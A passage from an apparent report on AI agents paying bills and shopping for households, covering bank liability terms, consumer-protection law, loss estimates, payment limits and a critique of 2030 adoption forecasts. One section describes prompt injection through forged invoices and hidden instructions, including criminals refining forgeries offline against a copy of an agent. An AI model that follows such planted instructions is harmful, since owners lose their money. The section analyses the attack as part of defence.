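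Suppose the agent picks the size 8 shoes and the user approves them without noticing the mistake. The simplest remedy is to send them back, since the shop still handles returns. If the shop refuses, the user can ask the bank that issued the card to dispute the charge. The bank then reclaims the money from the shop's bank, and the shop can contest the dispute with evidence.

The user's case would be weak. The usual grounds for a dispute are that the goods never arrived or were faulty, or that the cardholder didn't approve the charge. The shop can prove that it delivered the size 8 shoes on the order, and the wallet has a record of the user approving them. Approval therefore lets users stop the mistakes they spot, but it makes any they miss harder to dispute.

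In November 2026, American Express was the only credit card provider offering protection against incorrect purchases by AI, according to Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?*. Kiplinger also passes on advice for people who let agents pay, including giving the agent a separate account with a limited balance and turning on alerts for that account.

### The banks' new terms

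A household's agent would pay many bills from a bank account, where it faces more obstacles. By October 2026, four of the largest US banks were turning away agents that used a customer's login, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026). Outside agents could still see account information but couldn't move money on their own. Bank of America wants a human to approve money leaving an account, and it is restricting agents until it has worked out who is liable for their payments, as Albu reports in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (2026). The banks also have a commercial motive. Lenders have told regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits into products that pay more interest.

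Since some customers will share their logins anyway, the banks also changed their terms. In November, Citi, PNC and Citizens joined JPMorgan and Bank of America in holding customers responsible for what outside agents do, even after a hack, as Inteligencia explains in *AI Agent Liability* (2026). The banks say they won't reverse these transactions, even if they were mistakes.

A new section in Citi's user agreement (2026) makes the customer responsible if an AI agent misreads an instruction or exceeds its authority, "except as otherwise permitted under applicable law". If an agent logged in to pay an $84 electricity bill and sent $840, Citi would treat the payment as authorised, even though it contradicts the customer's instructions, and would accept no duty to investigate. If a thief gets the login from the agent, Citi treats the thief's transfers as authorised too. Customers must also monitor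 the agent themselves. These terms don't apply to AI tools that Citi provides.

Citi accepts liability, with some exceptions, when it fails to send a transfer on time or in the right amount. So if the customer asks for $84 and Citi sends $840, Citi pays, but the customer pays if the agent mistakenly asks for $840. A wrong account number is riskier still, because under the agreement a transfer may be final even if the number doesn't belong to the named payee.

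In the same month, bankers and lawyers debated the problem at the annual conference of The Clearing House, a bank-owned payments company. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that a bank may see what a shopping agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. An enforcement attorney from New York argued that AI providers should bear the losses when their software exceeds its instructions. By early December, California was examining whether banks were unfairly shifting losses to customers, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026).

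### What the law says about payments nobody wanted

American law protects bank customers better against thieves than against people they have given access to their accounts. Regulation E, which covers electronic transfers from bank accounts, caps a customer's loss from an unauthorised transfer at $50 if they report it within two days, and the cap rises if they report it later, as Backbase's *AI in banking* notes. But a transfer generally doesn't count as unauthorised if the customer gave the means of access to the person who made it. Under the official commentary, a customer who gives access to a relative or co-worker is fully liable even for transfers that exceed that person's authority, until the customer tells the bank that the person may no longer make transfers.

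It is unclear how a rule about persons applies to software. An AI system is not a legal person in the US, so a user, developer, platform or other legal party has to bear the loss, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026). A court could treat the agent as the customer's tool, or treat its provider as the person with access. Either way, a payment the agent made by honest mistake would probably count as authorised.

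The customer has a better argument if a hacker steals the login from the agent's provider, because the customer never gave the hacker access. Federal law stops banks from using a contract to take away rights under these rules, so Citi's term on leaked logins may not be enforceable. Lawyers expect lawsuits over such questions, according to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*.

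In the UK and the EU, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it. Banks must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, and customers bear at most £35 in the UK or €50 in the EU unless they acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. A correct login does not necessarily prove consent, so an agent's owner could argue that they agreed to pay €84, not €840. The bank could reply that giving a password to an outside program was grossly negligent.

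European law offers a safer route by letting companies get a licence to start payments on a customer's behalf. If such a payment was unauthorised, the bank refunds the customer, then recovers the money from the company if it was at fault. EU banks must also normally check the customer's identity in two ways, such as a phone and a fingerprint, before sending a payment. Small payments and payments to payees the customer has marked as trusted can be exempt, so an agent could pay the usual electricity company more easily than it could pay a stranger.

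British banks have also had to refund most victims of transfer scams since October 2024, up to £85,000 per claim. The rule doesn't cover plain mistakes, so if an agent enters the wrong account number, the bank only has to make reasonable efforts to recover the money. Regulators wrote the rule for people tricked by criminals, and it's unclear whether it applies when a forged invoice tricks only the agent.

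Shoppers in the UK and the EU can cancel most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason, so the wrong shoes might cost only the return postage. This right doesn't cover flights or hotel rooms for fixed dates, so Wagman's family would still have to pay for the most expensive mistakes.

Wagman suggests charging each kind of loss to whoever can prevent it most cheaply. The card industry did something similar when it introduced chips, by making companies that hadn't adopted them pay for certain counterfeit-card fraud. For agents, that is often the AI provider, which can correct a misreading for all its customers at once, but it is the owner when the instruction was ambiguous.

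### What the remaining errors cost

Refund rules affect a household mainly through the share of errors that somebody puts right. If an agent makes N payments with error rate q, and the share d of errors is put right, then

expected loss = N × q × (1 − d) × average loss per remaining error

The average consumer makes 5,640 payments in a decade. If 0.1% of them go wrong and each error has a 90% chance of being put right, the consumer can expect 0.56 uncorrected errors and has a 43% chance of at least one. If each uncorrected error costs $100, the expected loss is $56 over ten years.

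If one residual error in 100 costs $20,000, roughly the average loss in a British investment scam, a household's expected loss rises by $113, twice as much as all the ordinary errors add together. That $113 is an average across all households, of which only about six in 1,000 ever suffer the large loss.

Apart from the number of payments, these inputs are assumptions. The table changes them one at a time.

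| Change to the assumptions | Residual errors | Chance of at least one | Ordinary losses | Large losses | Households with a large loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 43% | $56 | $113 | 0.6% |
| 2,000 payments | 0.2 | 18% | $20 | $40 | 0.2% |
| Error rate of 1% | 5.6 | 99.6% | $560 | $1,130 | 5.5% |
| Error rate of 0.01% | 0.06 | 5.5% | $6 | $11 | 0.06% |
| Only 50% of errors put right | 2.8 | 94% | $280 | $560 | 2.8% |
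| One residual error in 10 is large | 0.56 | 43% | $51 | $1,130 | 5.5% |
| One residual error in 1,000 is large | 0.56 | 43% | $56 | $11 | 0.06% |
| A large error costs $100,000 | 0.56 | 43% | $56 | $560 | 0.6% |

The least certain input is the share of errors that are large. It matters as much as the error rate, but no benchmark measures it.

The household's losses also depend heavily on the banks' terms. If the banks reduced the share of errors they put right from 90% to 50%, the household would lose five times as much, the same as if the agent made five times as many errors.

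A limit of $500 per payment cuts the cost of a large error from $20,000 to $500, and its share of the expected loss from $113 to about $3. But the agent could repeat the error, and forty wrong payments of $500 also come to $20,000, so the owner needs a monthly limit as well. Kiplinger's separate account with a small balance also limits the total loss, as long as it can't be overdrawn or automatically refilled from the main account.

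These losses are small compared with the value of the time an agent saves. With the original assumptions, the expected loss is 3 cents per payment. If paying a bill takes two minutes and the owner values their time at $20 an hour, the agent saves time worth 67 cents. If each correction takes two hours of phone calls, that time adds 3.6 cents per payment, for a total cost of 6.6 cents. By this measure the agent is well worth using, even though its error rate is about 110 times the strictest household limit. With an error rate of 1%, the total cost would be 66 cents, and the agent would save almost nothing.

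An average like this is not enough to guide a family with $3,000 in savings, which could not absorb a $20,000 loss. It might sensibly pay much more than $113 to avoid the risk, or keep the agent away from any account that holds that much money.

### What approvals and limits cost

Approving every payment costs more than the losses it could prevent. At $20 an hour, a 20-second approval costs 11 cents of the owner's time, while catching every error would save 6.6 cents per payment. Catching every error would also require properly comparing each payment with its invoice. If that took a minute, it would cost 33 cents and use up half the time the agent saves.

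The owner would probably stop reading the approvals anyway. At an error rate of 0.1%, they would see about a thousand correct payments for every wrong one, and it is hard to stay alert for something so rare. An owner who taps the fingerprint reader out of habit won't catch the error, but the tap will still leave a record that they authorised the payment.

Approving only large payments makes more sense. If one payment in 20 is above $500 and each of these takes a minute to check, the owner spends about five hours over a decade, worth $94, and could prevent up to $110 in expected losses. The owner could save most of that time by checking large payments only when the payee is new or its account number has changed. This would miss some errors, such as paying the electricity company ten times too much, but an established supplier will usually return an overpayment.

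A limit costs little until it blocks a real bill. A $500 limit would allow the average American bill, which is a little above $400, but it would stop most rents and mortgages, and many card bills and tax payments. If it stopped one card bill a year and the owner noticed too late each time, $30 late fees would add up to $300 over the decade, nearly three times what the limit saves. Setting a separate limit for each payee avoids most of these blocked payments. The limit could be slightly above the rent for the landlord and $100 for an unfamiliar shop.

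### Fraud aimed at many agents at once

The calculations so far treat errors as accidents that happen to each household separately. Fraud is different because a criminal chooses when the agent fails and can repeat whatever works.

An agent has to read emails, invoices and web pages that other people wrote. Some may contain false details or hidden instructions, an attack known as prompt injection. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so a forgery that fools one customer's agent will probably fool many others.

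A criminal also needs only one success, so pass@k is the relevant score. Suppose an agent falls for one forged invoice in 1,000. A criminal who tries 1,000 different forgeries has a 63% chance that at least one works. They can run these trials on their own copy of the agent, where no bank or victim will notice, and then send the forgery that worked to everyone else who uses the same agent. It could fool those customers' agents close to 100% of the time. A record of 330,000 correct payments would be no evidence that the agent can resist this attack if none of the test invoices was forged.

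AI systems can generate thousands of convincing forged messages in seconds, each tailored to one person, according to a commentary in Fortune (2026).

Shared failures also make the losses much harder to insure. If a million households each have the original 0.6% chance of losing $20,000 over a decade, and the losses are independent, about 5,640 households will lose the money. The total will almost certainly be close to $113 million. An insurer could cover it by charging each household 94 cents a month, plus the insurer's own costs.

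Now suppose the same expected loss comes from a single possible attack that has a one in 18 chance of happening in the decade and would hit 100,000 households. The insurer will most likely pay nothing. But if the attack happens, the insurer owes $2 billion and has collected at most $113 million. Under Citi's current terms, customers could bear much of that loss.

Safeguards that seem excessive for accidents are therefore more useful against fraud. A $500 limit would cut the cost of the attack from $2 billion to $50 million if each agent paid once. Juan Pablo Ortega, a co-founder of the payments company Yuno, recommends a second verification for large payments, according to Axios' *AI's threat to your money* (2026). The verification helps most when it does not rely on the agent, for instance when the owner calls the supplier on a number from an old bill.

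The AI provider, unlike any household, can compare payments across customers. If 500 agents start paying the same unfamiliar account within an hour, the provider can stop all of them before the other 99,500 follow. A careful criminal would spread the money over many accounts, so the provider would also have to watch for a sudden rise in total payments to new payees.

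## Whether adoption forecasts allow for rare failures

The damage from a shared failure grows with the number of people who let the same few agents spend their money, and forecasters expect that number to grow fast. Agentic commerce is shopping in which an AI agent chooses, orders or pays. Five widely quoted forecasts put its value in 2030 at $190 billion to $1 trillion a year in the US and $1.5 trillion to $5 trillion worldwide. Several of the forecasters call trust an obstacle, but none of the published calculations includes an error rate, a refund cost, a liability assumption or a figure for customers who leave after a bad experience.

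### What the forecasts count

An adoption forecast can count a purchase even if no agent pays for it unattended. For example, someone who needs running shoes might ask a chatbot which pair to buy and then order it themselves. They might let an agent fill the basket and pay once they have approved the total. Or they might tell the agent to buy a new pair every six months and never look at the order. A forecast can count all three, but the agent pays unattended only in the last case.

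Estimates of AI's share of shopping can differ by a factor of more than 20, depending on whether they count all the sales AI drives or only the purchases agents make. Before the Thanksgiving sales of 2026, the software company Salesforce projected that AI would drive $75.8 billion, or 21%, of the $357 billion that shoppers worldwide would spend that week, according to International Business Times' *AI Shopping Agents Took Black Friday by Storm* (2026). Agents made less than 1% of the transactions.

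Bain's *2030 Forecast* (2025) has the clearest definition. The consultancy counts purchases that agents initiate, influence or complete, but not those where AI helps only with search. It expects these purchases to reach $300 billion to $500 billion, or 15% to 25% of US online sales. Its closing prediction that AI will be "completing up to a quarter of transactions" is a much stronger claim, because a purchase can count towards the 25% when an agent fills the basket but a person checks it and pays.

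McKinsey's figures are the largest. Schumacher, Roberts and Giebel (2025), in *The agentic commerce opportunity*, expect agents to "orchestrate" $900 billion to $1 trillion of US consumer retail revenue and $3 trillion to $5 trillion worldwide. They count goods but not services or purchases by businesses. They don't define "orchestrate", but in the shopping trip they describe, the agent shows the customer a shortlist to approve before it pays.

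Morgan Stanley's *Here Come the Shopping Bots* (2025) comes closest to describing unattended payment. Its "agentic shoppers" compare prices and find rare items, and they anticipate recurring purchases, such as groceries, "with minimal user intervention". The bank expects them to spend $190 billion to $385 billion in the US.

The other two forecasts use looser terms. EMARKETER's *Retail's AI reckoning* (2026) projects that "AI-driven commerce" in the US will grow from under $50 billion in 2026 to nearly $300 billion in 2030. Juniper Research expects $1.5 trillion of agentic commerce spending worldwide, according to ICTbusiness' *Agentic Commerce Set to Generate $1.5 Trillion by 2030*. Neither public summary explains whether a purchase still counts if a person makes the payment.

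| Forecast for 2030 | Amount | What it counts | Published method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schumacher and colleagues (McKinsey) | $900 billion to $1 trillion in the US, $3 to $5 trillion worldwide | Sales of goods that agents "orchestrate" | One footnote: census data and forecast adoption rates |
| Morgan Stanley | $190 to $385 billion in the US | Spending through agentic shoppers, including recurring orders | Survey results, without the full calculation |
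| Bain | $300 to $500 billion in the US | Purchases that agents initiate, influence or complete | None |
| EMARKETER | Nearly $300 billion in the US | "AI-driven commerce" | None in the public summary |
| Juniper Research | $1.5 trillion worldwide | "Agentic commerce spending" | None in the public summary |

### Where the numbers come from

The US forecasts from Morgan Stanley, Bain and EMARKETER start from nearly the same market. Dividing each forecast's dollar figure by its percentage of online sales gives total online sales of $1.9 trillion to $2 trillion in 2030. The forecasts range from $190 billion to $500 billion almost entirely because they give agents different shares of that total. McKinsey's $1 trillion would be about half of such a market, but McKinsey starts from consumer retail in general.

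The forecasts depend almost entirely on the adoption rate, and the forecasters say very little about how they chose it. Schumacher and colleagues mention "moderate assumptions" about how ready shops will be for agents, but don't give the rates.

In Morgan Stanley's survey, 30% to 40% of people who used language models reported buying something through them in the past month. From this and the number of users, the bank estimates that about 23% of Americans did so. It doesn't explain how it gets from 23% of people in 2025 to 10% of spending in 2030. The 23% also seems to rest on a broad definition of buying through AI, given how few orders agents placed a year later. It is compatible with that low number of orders if those shoppers used AI for only a small part of their purchases. One in 25, for example, would come to about 0.9% of all orders.

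McKinsey's evidence that agents will be good enough is weak when applied to payments. Schumacher and colleagues cite the growth of METR's 50% time horizons, which provide little evidence about error rates of one in 1,000 or lower.

They also cite new products, including a checkout inside ChatGPT, as signs that agentic commerce is imminent. OpenAI launched that checkout in September 2025 and closed it within six months, according to the investment firm Activant Capital. OpenAI has since returned to payments with ChatGPT Wallet, so this was mainly a delay, but a forecast from October 2025 could not have allowed for the closure.

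### Trust in the text and in the calculation

Schumacher and colleagues devote a chapter to trust and risk. They warn that one faulty prompt could set off a series of mistakes, such as a wrongly booked flight or a purchase the customer never agreed to, and that small errors can grow as they pass between connected agents. They add that countries don't agree on who is responsible. They write that progress towards the $3 trillion to $5 trillion market will depend heavily on how well companies deal with these problems, but they don't estimate how much smaller the market would be if companies dealt with them badly.

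The other forecasters discuss trust more briefly. Bain expects agents to become routine once consumer trust and infrastructure are in place, and Juniper Research calls trust the number one barrier. Juniper also expects that, for the foreseeable future, agents will supplement ordinary online checkouts rather than replace them. Morgan Stanley thinks companies need to develop better products and consumers need to change their habits.

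An adoption rate can include distrust without a separate line for it. If 40% of spending would go through a perfect agent and people trust the real one with a quarter of that, the forecaster may write 10%. But nobody else can then work out what would happen if agents made twice as many errors. A survey from 2025 also reflects only the distrust people felt before they had used agents much, not their reaction to failures that haven't happened yet.

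Rare failures belong in a pessimistic scenario, which Morgan Stanley doesn't publish. The bank describes the low end of its range, a 10% share, as likely and the high end, 20%, as optimistic.

Including a rare disaster in a forecast would lower the average only a little. Suppose there is a one in five chance that a large fraud or a faulty update halves agents' sales in 2030. Average expected sales would then be $171 billion, 10% below the $190 billion expected without the disaster. However, actual sales would be either $190 billion or $95 billion, and in the second case a payment company that had planned for $171 billion would have overestimated sales by 80%.

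### What agents have bought so far

Agents made fewer than 1% of US purchases over Black Friday and Cyber Monday in 2026, according to Ndidi Oteh, the head of Accenture's marketing business, quoted in *Top AI execs dissect the great uneven adoption* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Payment companies report even lower shares, with Adyen putting agents at under 0.5% of what it processed.

Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* that Stripe, another processor, recorded $20 million in agent orders over the weekend. Agents' share would be about 0.05% of the $40 billion Stripe processed in total a year earlier. The lowest estimate, from Search Engine Journal's *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (2026), is that agents placed one order in 6,150, or 0.016%.

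These estimates differ by a factor of 30 or more, partly because each company sees different shops. Agents can also be hard to recognise. Forter, a fraud-prevention company, found in *Agentic BFCM* (2026) that 80% of agent orders in its network went through the shop's ordinary web pages, where the agent fills in the forms as a person would. A company that isn't looking for agent orders may mistake some of these for human ones.

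The numbers are low partly because of shops. A test of 200 websites found that about half of large retailers and popular brands don't let AI assistants complete a purchase, according to 凤凰网's *美国AI代理购物迎“黑五”大考* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site. In one attempt, Muse, a personal agent that Meta launched in September 2026, failed to buy windscreen wipers from a car-parts shop. It waited 17 hours and then suggested the user order them from Amazon.

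The 2030 totals are still possible. To reach Morgan Stanley's 10% of sales in four years, the agents' share would have to slightly more than double every year from 0.5%, or grow about fivefold every year from one order in 6,150. Forter's network had 197 times as many agent orders as in the 2025 season, although the number had started from almost nothing. Stripe's head of economic research told the New York Times that the technology was three months old and that people who tried it seemed to come back. Oteh expects agents to reach about 10% around Cyber Monday in 2027, three years ahead of Morgan Stanley's likely case.

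EMARKETER's figure for 2026, on the other hand, is hard to reconcile with what agents have ordered. EMARKETER puts AI-driven commerce at roughly 3% of US online sales this year, at least three times the agents' share over the Black Friday weekend. The most likely explanation is that the figure includes sales in which a person placed the order.

This experience provides very little evidence about rare failures. Stripe's $20 million comes to about 92,000 orders at Forter's average of $218 an order. With an error rate of 0.1%, about 92 of those orders would have gone wrong, too few for most shoppers to have heard of one. With a rate of 0.001%, about one would have. Most people who say they like their agent have not yet experienced an expensive mistake by it.

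### What people would hand over

People answer questions about advice differently from questions about money. In January 2026, Accenture surveyed 25,590 consumers in 16 countries. Lichtenberg reports that 74% would trust a personal AI agent more than their best friend to buy something for them, but only 9% were open to fully autonomous shopping.

If that 9% handed over all their online shopping and each spent as much as the average shopper, unattended purchases would make up 9% of online sales. Even this extreme case falls just short of the share Morgan Stanley considers likely. Unless attitudes change by 2030, most of the forecast spending will still involve a person. Attitudes could easily change, since few survey respondents had used such an agent.

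Other surveys found similar gaps. A poll for Visa found that 54% of American adults had used AI for at least one shopping task, while 23% trusted it to handle transactions (Wahba, 2026, *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*). A survey by Adyen found that 64% of people in Australia use AI to shop, but most don't trust it to complete a purchase (Gupta, 2026, *Retailers go all in on AI, shoppers hit the brakes at checkout*).

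Shoppers seem to behave accordingly. More than half of the people who now use AI for research they once did on Amazon still buy there, according to PYMNTS's *Retailers See AI Shoppers but Still Can’t Connect Visits to Sales* (2026). As the title suggests, retailers can't trace which visits by agents led to a sale. Unless that tracking improves, nobody will be able to check any forecast of influenced purchases properly in 2030.

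The caution is reasonable. In autumn 2026, Visa sent 22 AI agents on 15 shopping trips each for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance. Wahba reports that only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion. Many agents misunderstood what the shopper wanted or failed to ask about details such as whether the television had to work with a games console. According to 凤凰网, the agent still decided to buy in 54% of the failed trips, which is about 76 of the 330 trips, or 23%. Not all of these would have been wrong purchases, and the test stopped before any real payment.

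Buying an unsuitable television is also a different kind of error from making a wrong payment. If the agent pays the right shop $600 on the right day for a television the owner can't use, the bank's ledger is still correct. The per-payment error rate therefore leaves out a kind of failure that can happen when an agent shops but not when it pays an electricity bill.

### How many orders would go wrong

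None of the forecasters estimates how many errors would come with its projected spending. If the average order is worth $100, Morgan Stanley's lower figure of $190 billion means 1.9 billion orders a year. At an error rate of 0.1%, 1.9 million of them would go wrong every year, or about 5,200 a day. At 0.001%, 19,000 would go wrong every year, or 52 a day.

| Forecast | Orders a year at $100 each | Wrong orders at 0.1% | Wrong orders at 0.001% |
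|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley, likely ($190 billion) | 1.9 billion | 1.9 million | 19,000 |
| Morgan Stanley, optimistic ($385 billion) | 3.85 billion | 3.85 million | 38,500 |
| EMARKETER (about $300 billion) | 3 billion | 3 million | 30,000 |
| Bain, upper figure ($500 billion) | 5 billion | 5 million | 50,000 |
| Schumacher and colleagues, US upper figure ($1 trillion) | 10 billion | 10 million | 100,000 |
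| Juniper Research, worldwide ($1.5 trillion) | 15 billion | 15 million | 150,000 |
| Schumacher and colleagues, worldwide upper figure ($5 trillion) | 50 billion | 50 million | 500,000 |

The table counts every purchase as one an agent placed, so it overstates the errors for any forecast that includes purchases agents only influenced. If agents completed only a fifth of the purchases in Bain's upper figure, they would get one million orders wrong at a 0.1% error rate, instead of five million.

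The $100 is also a guess, and sources conflict on it. Forter reports an average of $218 for agent orders and $98 for direct purchases. But according to 凤凰网, agents made 0.4% of online transactions worldwide and only 0.2% by value, which would make their average order half the size of everyone else's. The two sources probably cover different shops and countries.

For the same total spending, larger orders mean fewer errors, but each involves more money. From September to November 2026, agent orders in Forter's network averaged $237, and 4% were above $1,000. At that average, $190 billion would be about 800 million orders. With an error rate of 0.1%, about 800,000 of them would go wrong. If errors were equally common at every price, about 32,000 of those would be orders above $1,000.

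Even millions of errors across a whole country are rare for each shopper. The US has about 270 million adults. If the 23% who trust AI with transactions placed all 1.9 billion orders, each would place about 31 a year. At an error rate of 0.1%, each would see a wrong order every 33 years. The average consumer makes 564 payments a year and, at the same error rate, would see a wrong one every 21 months if an agent made them all.

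Juniper Research's figures suggest even lighter use. The firm also forecasts 1.3 billion users of agentic commerce by 2031, according to MediaPost's *Agentic Commerce Forecast To Reach 1.3B Users By 2031* (2026). Dividing its forecast of spending in 2030 by that number gives about $1,150 per person a year, or roughly one $100 order a month. The two forecasts are for different years, but the result is far below what an agent would spend if it ran a household's finances.

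The direct cost of errors would also be small. If 0.1% of $190 billion in orders were wrong, that would be $190 million, and shops would take back much of the merchandise as ordinary returns. A forecaster who left out refund costs would hardly change the total.

Lost customers could matter much more. Suppose that each error has a 50% chance of making the user give up on agents for good. With n orders a year and an error rate of q, the share of users who remain after five years is

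(1 − q/2)^(5n)

| Error rate | 30 orders a year | 200 payments a year | 564 payments a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 47% | 0.7% | practically nil |
| 0.1% | 93% | 61% | 24% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 95% | 87% |
| 0.001% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 98.6% |

The 50% figure is invented, and many people would surely forgive a small mistake such as a duplicate order, but the pattern doesn't depend on the exact figure. An agent with a 0.1% error rate keeps nearly all of its occasional shoppers but loses three-quarters of the users who have it make every payment. A forecast can therefore ignore errors at that rate and still be about right for occasional shopping, but not for unattended household payments.

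The formula also leaves out how people react to errors that happen to others. A report of one person's stolen savings could drive away users who have never had a wrong order themselves. Fraud makes such stories likely. Lichtenberg reports that Ami Badani, the marketing chief of the chip designer Arm, cited an article's count of 4,000 new shopping websites in eight days of November 2026, one in five of them run by scammers. Badani expects security risks to rise but agrees with Oteh that agents will reach 10% within a year.

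### The best case for leaving errors out

The forecasters have a good defence because most of the purchases they count probably involve a person at the checkout who can stop some of the mistakes. ChatGPT Wallet, for example, still involves a person at the checkout for every order.

Shops also routinely take back unwanted purchases. In the shopping trip that Schumacher and colleagues describe, the agent starts the return, books the collection and tells the customer when the refund arrives.

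People have also accepted payment systems with similar failure rates before. The fraud rate for remote payments with European cards is not far below the 0.1% in these examples, and shoppers kept using their cards. The comparison is imperfect because a refund is much more certain after card fraud than after an agent's mistake, but the difference is minor for a $100 order from a shop that accepts returns.

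This defence covers most of Bain's forecast, since a person still makes the payment when an agent only influences a purchase. It probably covers much of McKinsey's too, because that forecast is limited to goods and the customer approves a shortlist. If EMARKETER's 3% for 2026 includes orders that people placed themselves, its 2030 figure presumably does too. Juniper Research's $1.5 trillion is harder to judge without a definition, but the firm expects ordinary checkouts to survive, which suggests that people will remain involved in many purchases.

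Human review at checkout and returns protect only some of the purchases in Morgan Stanley's forecast. The bank thinks groceries could be the largest source of growth over the next five years, and recurring orders "with minimal user intervention" may go through without a person reviewing them at checkout. Returns also help less with groceries, because a shop is unlikely to take back perishable food such as milk.

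A single wrong grocery order costs little. A household that lets an agent place a $60 order every week makes 520 orders in a decade. At an error rate of 0.1%, it can expect about half an error in that time, or a loss of around $30. A persistent error would cost more. If the agent added an unwanted $15 item every week and nobody noticed for three months, the household would lose $195.

### Unattended bills

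For recurring bills, all three parts of the defence fail. Nobody is watching at the checkout, because the owner uses an agent to avoid having to pay attention. A $2,000 rent payment sent to the wrong account can't be returned like a purchase from a shop. And if the agent pays by bank transfer, the owner doesn't have the card protections that made people comfortable with the risk of fraud.

The forecasts mostly exclude these payments. Schumacher and colleagues leave out services, including electricity, insurance and phone bills. Morgan Stanley, Bain and EMARKETER forecast agents' share of online retail sales, which don't include rent, mortgages, taxes or transfers between a household's own accounts. These forecasts could therefore prove right whether or not agents take over paying household bills.

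Success in shopping would also be weak evidence that agents were ready to pay bills. If a person approved each of 1.9 billion orders, the records would show how often the agent and the person together made a mistake. To learn how often the agent alone would have been wrong, the provider would have to count the orders that people refused or corrected, and exclude those where the shopper had changed their mind.
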